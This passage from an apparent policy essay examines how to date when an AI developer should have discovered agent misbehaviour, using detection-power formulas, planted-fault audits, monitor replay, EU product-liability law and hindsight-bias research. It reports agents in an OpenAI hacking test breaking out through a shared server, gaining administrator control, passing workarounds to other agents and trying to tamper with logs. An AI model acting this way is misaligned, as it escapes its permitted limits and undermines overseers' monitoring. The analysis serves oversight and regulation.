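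It may be more useful to compare different parts of one company. OpenAI says it had mostly monitored its models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, and less so in research work such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the website LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' traffic, would have caught the problem. A company that already uses a tool elsewhere can hardly call it too expensive or experimental. OpenAI did have a reason to turn off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, since they would have hidden what the models could do, but a monitor that only watched would not have blocked anything.

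### Counting the effort

Hours, dollars and reviewed runs are easy to record, but they don't measure how well a developer searched. Suppose one developer reviews 2,000 runs a day with a monitor that recognises 1% of faults, and a competitor reviews 200 a day with one that recognises 50%. The competitor would find faults five times as fast.

A court also has to decide how much effort is enough. Fifteen years after the tug case, Hand proposed a formula under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes this formula as the negligence standard that legal writers cite most often.

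Suppose a developer could review 60,000 runs in a month at $1 each, for a total of $60,000. If a certain fault is present, the review has an 83% chance of finding it in time to prevent $2 million of harm. If there was a 10% chance that the model had the fault, the review was worth about $167,000 and the developer should have paid for it. At a 1% chance, it was worth less than $17,000 and the developer could reasonably have skipped it. Whether skipping the review was reasonable therefore depends on how likely the fault seemed beforehand, which is hard to judge fairly once everybody knows it was there.

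### The chance of finding a fault

The 83% comes from a formula for the power of a search. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *r* of a model's runs, and a reviewer who sees it recognises it with probability *d*, the detector recall. A randomly chosen run then has a chance *rd* of containing the fault and revealing it to the reviewer. If the runs are independent, the chance that the reviewer misses the fault in all of *n* runs is (1 − *rd*)^*n*, so the chance of finding it at least once is

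1 − (1 − *rd*)^*n*.

For rare faults, this reaches 50% after about 0.69/*rd* runs and 95% after about 3/*rd*.

Suppose that from 1 June a developer's agents exceed their permissions in one run in 10,000. The developer reviews 2,000 random runs a day with a recall of 0.3, so *rd* is 0.00003. The chance of detection reaches 50% after about 23,000 runs, on day 12, and 95% after about 100,000 runs, on day 50. The table shows how the dates change if the two sides disagree about recall.

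| Detector recall | 50% chance of detection | 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Day 35 (5 July) | Day 150 (28 October) |
| 0.3 | Day 12 (12 June) | Day 50 (20 July) |
| 0.6 | Day 6 (6 June) | Day 25 (25 June) |

The 95% date therefore comes 125 days later if recall was 0.1 than if it was 0.6. If the federal bill's daily fines ran from such a date, which they don't, a dispute over recall could affect up to $125 million in fines. The frequency of the fault, *r*, matters just as much as recall, because halving either one doubles the time needed. However, *r* should be easier to estimate after an incident, since the developer can then search all its logs for the known fault.

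Lawmakers would also have to choose between the two columns. If the constructive discovery date is set where the chance of discovery reaches 50%, half the developers that run exactly this search will miss it through bad luck, compared with one in 20 if it is set at 95%. The later date seems much fairer for a rule that imposes fines, although the authorities would be notified later.

A developer that finds nothing can use the same arithmetic to estimate how common the fault could still be. Under the *rule of three*, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no events less than about 5% of the time. After 50 days without a find, the developer in the illustration has reviewed 100,000 runs, so the rate of faults its reviewers would recognise is probably below 3 in 100,000. Dividing by the recall of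 0.3 gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the fault itself. At a million runs a month, up to 100 could still contain the fault.

### Measuring recall with planted faults

An auditor can measure recall before an incident by planting known faults among the records that reviewers read. If the auditor plants 50 transcripts of misbehaviour and the reviewers flag 15, the estimated recall is 0.3. With so few planted transcripts, the true value could plausibly be between 0.19 and 0.44, which puts the 95% date between day 35 and day 79. With 500 planted and 150 flagged, the range narrows to between 0.26 and 0.34 and the date falls between day 45 and day 58, which reduces the possible dispute from 125 days to 13.

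The planted faults must resemble the faults that matter. A monitor might detect 90% of crude attempts to delete files but almost no cases of an agent quietly using somebody else's password. A single average would misrepresent both, so the auditor should report recall separately for each type of fault. The auditor should also choose the planted faults before any incident and hide them from the reviewers, who might otherwise read more carefully than usual.

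OpenAI plans something similar for its security monitoring, with automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work. If it recorded the success rates by date, a court could use those rates instead of experts' guesses.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Planted faults can't reveal how many real ones remain. For that, a developer could have two teams search the same records separately and compare their finds. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 finds are 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults:

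12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams have together found 16 different faults, so about four remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the teams had shared five finds instead of six, it would have been seven unfound faults, and with seven shared finds, about two.

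The method also assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone to find, and both teams may use the same monitor. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the teams had found nine faults in common, the method would have suggested that almost none remained, though both teams might just have missed the same ones. If the teams divided the work between them, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. A regulator should therefore want teams with different tools but the same assignment, and should treat the estimate as a minimum.

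### When runs are not independent

The formula for a single search has a similar weakness. A recall of 0.3 could mean that a monitor has a 30% chance of recognising any fault each time it appears, or that it always recognises 30% of the kinds of fault and never recognises the rest. In the second case, the chance of having found a randomly chosen kind of fault by day 50 would be 30%, where the formula gives 95%, and further reading would not raise it. Most real monitors are probably somewhere in between, which is another reason to measure recall for each kind of fault.

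Runs can also influence one another. OpenAI's agents left messages for other agents, so when one agent found a way around the controls, others became more likely to use it. OpenAI also found that some kinds of unauthorised probing became more common during the training of the model behind the intrusion. A failure that occurred in one in 10,000 runs in May might occur in one in 100 by July. An expert who applied the July rate to May would put the constructive discovery date too early.

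Misbehaviour also clusters around certain tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test in the Hugging Face case. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If the misbehaving runs in the illustration were divided in the same way, a developer that read only runs of unsolved tasks would find the fault about four times as fast, and the 95% date would move from day 50 to day 12. Reading a random sample is therefore not necessarily the most diligent approach. The test's creators had already warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have chosen to read runs of the unsolved tasks first without hindsight.

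### Running the monitor again

Replay avoids much of this calculation because it uses what the agents actually did. If the logs are complete, it doesn't require estimating *r* or assuming that runs are independent. It also produces the date needed for a reporting rule.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI ran its auto-review system over records of runs involved in the incident. In this system, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. OpenAI already offered the system to customers but had not used it in the hacking tests. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

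That is good evidence that an existing tool could recognise this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't establish a constructive discovery date, because OpenAI hasn't published the day of the first flag. OpenAI does say that another tool, its expanded monitoring of the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so by about 10 July. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired by 13 July, the day the intrusion ended. However, OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, and a developer isn't careless for not using a tool it hadn't built yet. The company also acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at recognising this type of behaviour when reviewing past runs.

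OpenAI published neither the number of false alarms nor the cost. Without that number, a replay is weak evidence, since a tool that flagged every run would also have caught the intrusion. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 0.3 wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. At 2,000 runs a day, it raises about 20 false alarms every day and one real alarm every 17 days, or more than 330 false alarms for each real one. If the staff who read the alarms recognise only half of the real ones, the effective recall is 0.15 and the 95% date moves from day 50 to day 100.

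The first alarm in a replay also depends on how sensitive the tool is. OpenAI lists several events on the shared server that might have triggered one:

| What sets off the alarm | First date in OpenAI's records |
|---|---|
| An agent stores a file on the server | 20 April |
| An agent attacks the server to reach the internet, and fails | 8 May |
| Agents reach the internet through the server | 26 May |
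| Agents gain administrator control of the server | 26 June |
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | 8 July |

The dates span 79 days. An alarm on 20 April would have been correct in the sense that agents weren't supposed to store files there, but hardly anyone would have called one stray file a safety incident. A court should use the sensitivity the developer had set at the time, or the setting other users of the tool normally chose.

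A correct alarm would not necessarily have led a person to act. On 27 June, responders investigated a real alert and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has since made a rule that teams should pause the activity if they can't determine within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. If a rule like that were already in force, a court could be more confident about what should have happened after an alarm.

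A developer may also use "replay" to mean putting the model in a reconstructed situation and watching what it does. OpenAI did this before it restored limited internal access to its model for very long tasks, and warned that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the misbehaviour. This is a reasonable way to test new safeguards but a poor way to establish a date. After the intrusion, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions from its public products. If a reconstruction with the wrong settings made the fault in the illustration 100 times rarer, the 95% date would move from day 50 to more than 13 years later.

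### Whose tools set the standard

Replay requires choosing which tool to use. If the law uses the developer's own tool, a developer with a poor monitor faces an easy standard, and building a better one makes its deadlines stricter. A standard based on what anybody could have discovered avoids this problem, and European product-liability law has used one for decades.

Under a 1985 directive, producers must pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were careful. They can avoid liability by proving that, when they put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Britain's version of this defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that the British wording would excuse any producer that took its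 industry's standard precautions.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice explained that the test is the general state of knowledge, including the most advanced, rather than industry practice. What the producer itself knew or could have known doesn't matter, because the law presumes that it was informed. But the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misinterpret the words.

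An AI laboratory would presumably be judged against published monitoring methods, but not against methods a competitor keeps secret. This standard would be stricter than a test of industry practice, because a method can be public for a year before anyone uses it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old law for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. Under the defence, the period for judging what anyone could have discovered now extends for as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. The accompanying explanations, published by the Council of the European Union (2024), confirm that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company actually knew.

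Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 with a fault that no known method can find, and in June somebody publishes a method that can. If the developer still updates the model, it would probably lose the defence for harm that the fault causes after June. A reporting rule could likewise set the constructive discovery date no earlier than June. Allowing the developer some extra time to adopt the method would be fair, because the directive determines who pays for an injury, while a reporting rule penalises a company for being late.

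However, the directive can't serve as a reporting rule. It compensates individuals, so neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could use it. Member states may also withdraw the defence for some kinds of product and make companies pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. That can make sense for compensation, but not for a reporting deadline, because no one can report an undiscoverable fault.

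The objective standard also seems too demanding for a small developer if "accessible" includes every preprint. A workable compromise would set two minimum requirements. If a developer already used a suitable monitor elsewhere, it would have to use that monitor on its internal tests too. It would also have to adopt a published method once that method had been on an official list for, say, 90 days. The list would take work to maintain, but it would be clear when each tool became compulsory.

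### What hindsight does to the judgment

Whichever measure a court uses, whoever judges the search will already know about the incident it missed. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from *outcome bias*, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect on 76 Stanford students. All of them listened to roughly half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood that the operator could prevent would cause $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worthwhile if the annual chance of such a flood was above 10%.

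Some students acted as city planners and decided whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. A third group also heard warnings about hindsight and instructions to think of other ways events could have turned out.

| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
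|---|---|
| Planners, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors with the extra warnings | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the planners probably gave the better answer, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and a flood also required something to block the bridge. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people can also underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. The experiment was small, and the students answered individually, without deliberating as a jury.

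Later work mostly supports the finding. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They found that people rated harm as more probable after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one, and were therefore more likely to find negligence. An experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found that professional judges who knew the outcome also thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

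The evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records three attempts to repeat a 1975 experiment on hindsight, two of which failed. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. In *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, knowing the outcome raised people's estimates of probability but didn't change their judgments of negligence. The negligence result is only slightly reassuring for a constructive-knowledge clock, because a discovery date depends directly on how easy the fault seems to have been to find.

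Telling people to ignore what they know about the outcome may sometimes reduce hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew what had happened gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to answer as if they didn't know, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. But most jurors in the drawbridge study still blamed the city after the judge gave them a similar instruction, so a legislature shouldn't rely on a warning to the court to prevent the bias.

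### Judging the search without the outcome

A developer could instead file a search plan before anything goes wrong. The plan would specify how many runs the developer reviews each day, which monitor it uses, the monitor's recall, as measured by an auditor using planted faults, and how quickly staff must open alerts. If the developer in the illustration had filed such a plan, stopped its reviews on 1 June and found the fault on 1 September, a court could calculate that the planned reviews would have had a 95% chance of finding it by 20 July. With 15 days to report, the deadline would have been 4 August. If the developer had followed the plan and still missed the fault, its report would not have been late.

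Developers would file undemanding plans, so the regulator would have to review each plan when it arrived and be able to reject it. Kamin and Rachlinski warn that people can underestimate a danger that hasn't yet appeared, and the regulator might do the same. It could reduce this risk by comparing all the developers' plans and requiring new ones every six months. Without new plans, an out-of-date plan would protect a developer that ignored a much better monitor.

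Keeping logs makes replay possible but doesn't prevent hindsight bias, and may worsen it, because anyone searching billions of runs for early signs of a known incident will probably find some. A law should therefore require developers to keep their old monitors and settings as well as the logs, so that an investigator can test what the monitor in use on 1 June would have flagged that day. The logs should also be stored where the agents can't access them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their message records, though none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

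The logs must also cover a long enough period. For example, a replay limited to the week in July that METR and Redwood examined could not have produced a date in May. Under the European product-liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, unless the company can rebut that presumption. If a developer deleted logs it was supposed to keep, a reporting law could similarly penalize it by presuming that a replay would have raised an alarm.

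The most direct way to prevent hindsight bias is to use assessors who don't know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the defendant's care before learning what happened, and they think it may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely. But they see great practical difficulties, because jurors will usually guess that an accident happened.

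This is easier with AI logs. An investigator could mix the 27 June alert with 99 ordinary alerts, remove the names and dates, and ask ten security specialists which ones they would escalate. If eight chose the June alert and few chose the others, the developer would struggle to argue that its importance was visible only in hindsight. If two chose it, the responders' decision to let the test continue would look much more reasonable. The specialists would need the same information the responders had, and about as little time.

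The Hugging Face intrusion is so well known that many specialists would recognise the details. For famous cases, an investigator could use an AI reviewer whose training data ended before the incident and so can't include the outcome. But the result would depend on the model's capability, and a weak model's failure to detect a problem would be little evidence of what a competent engineer would have noticed.
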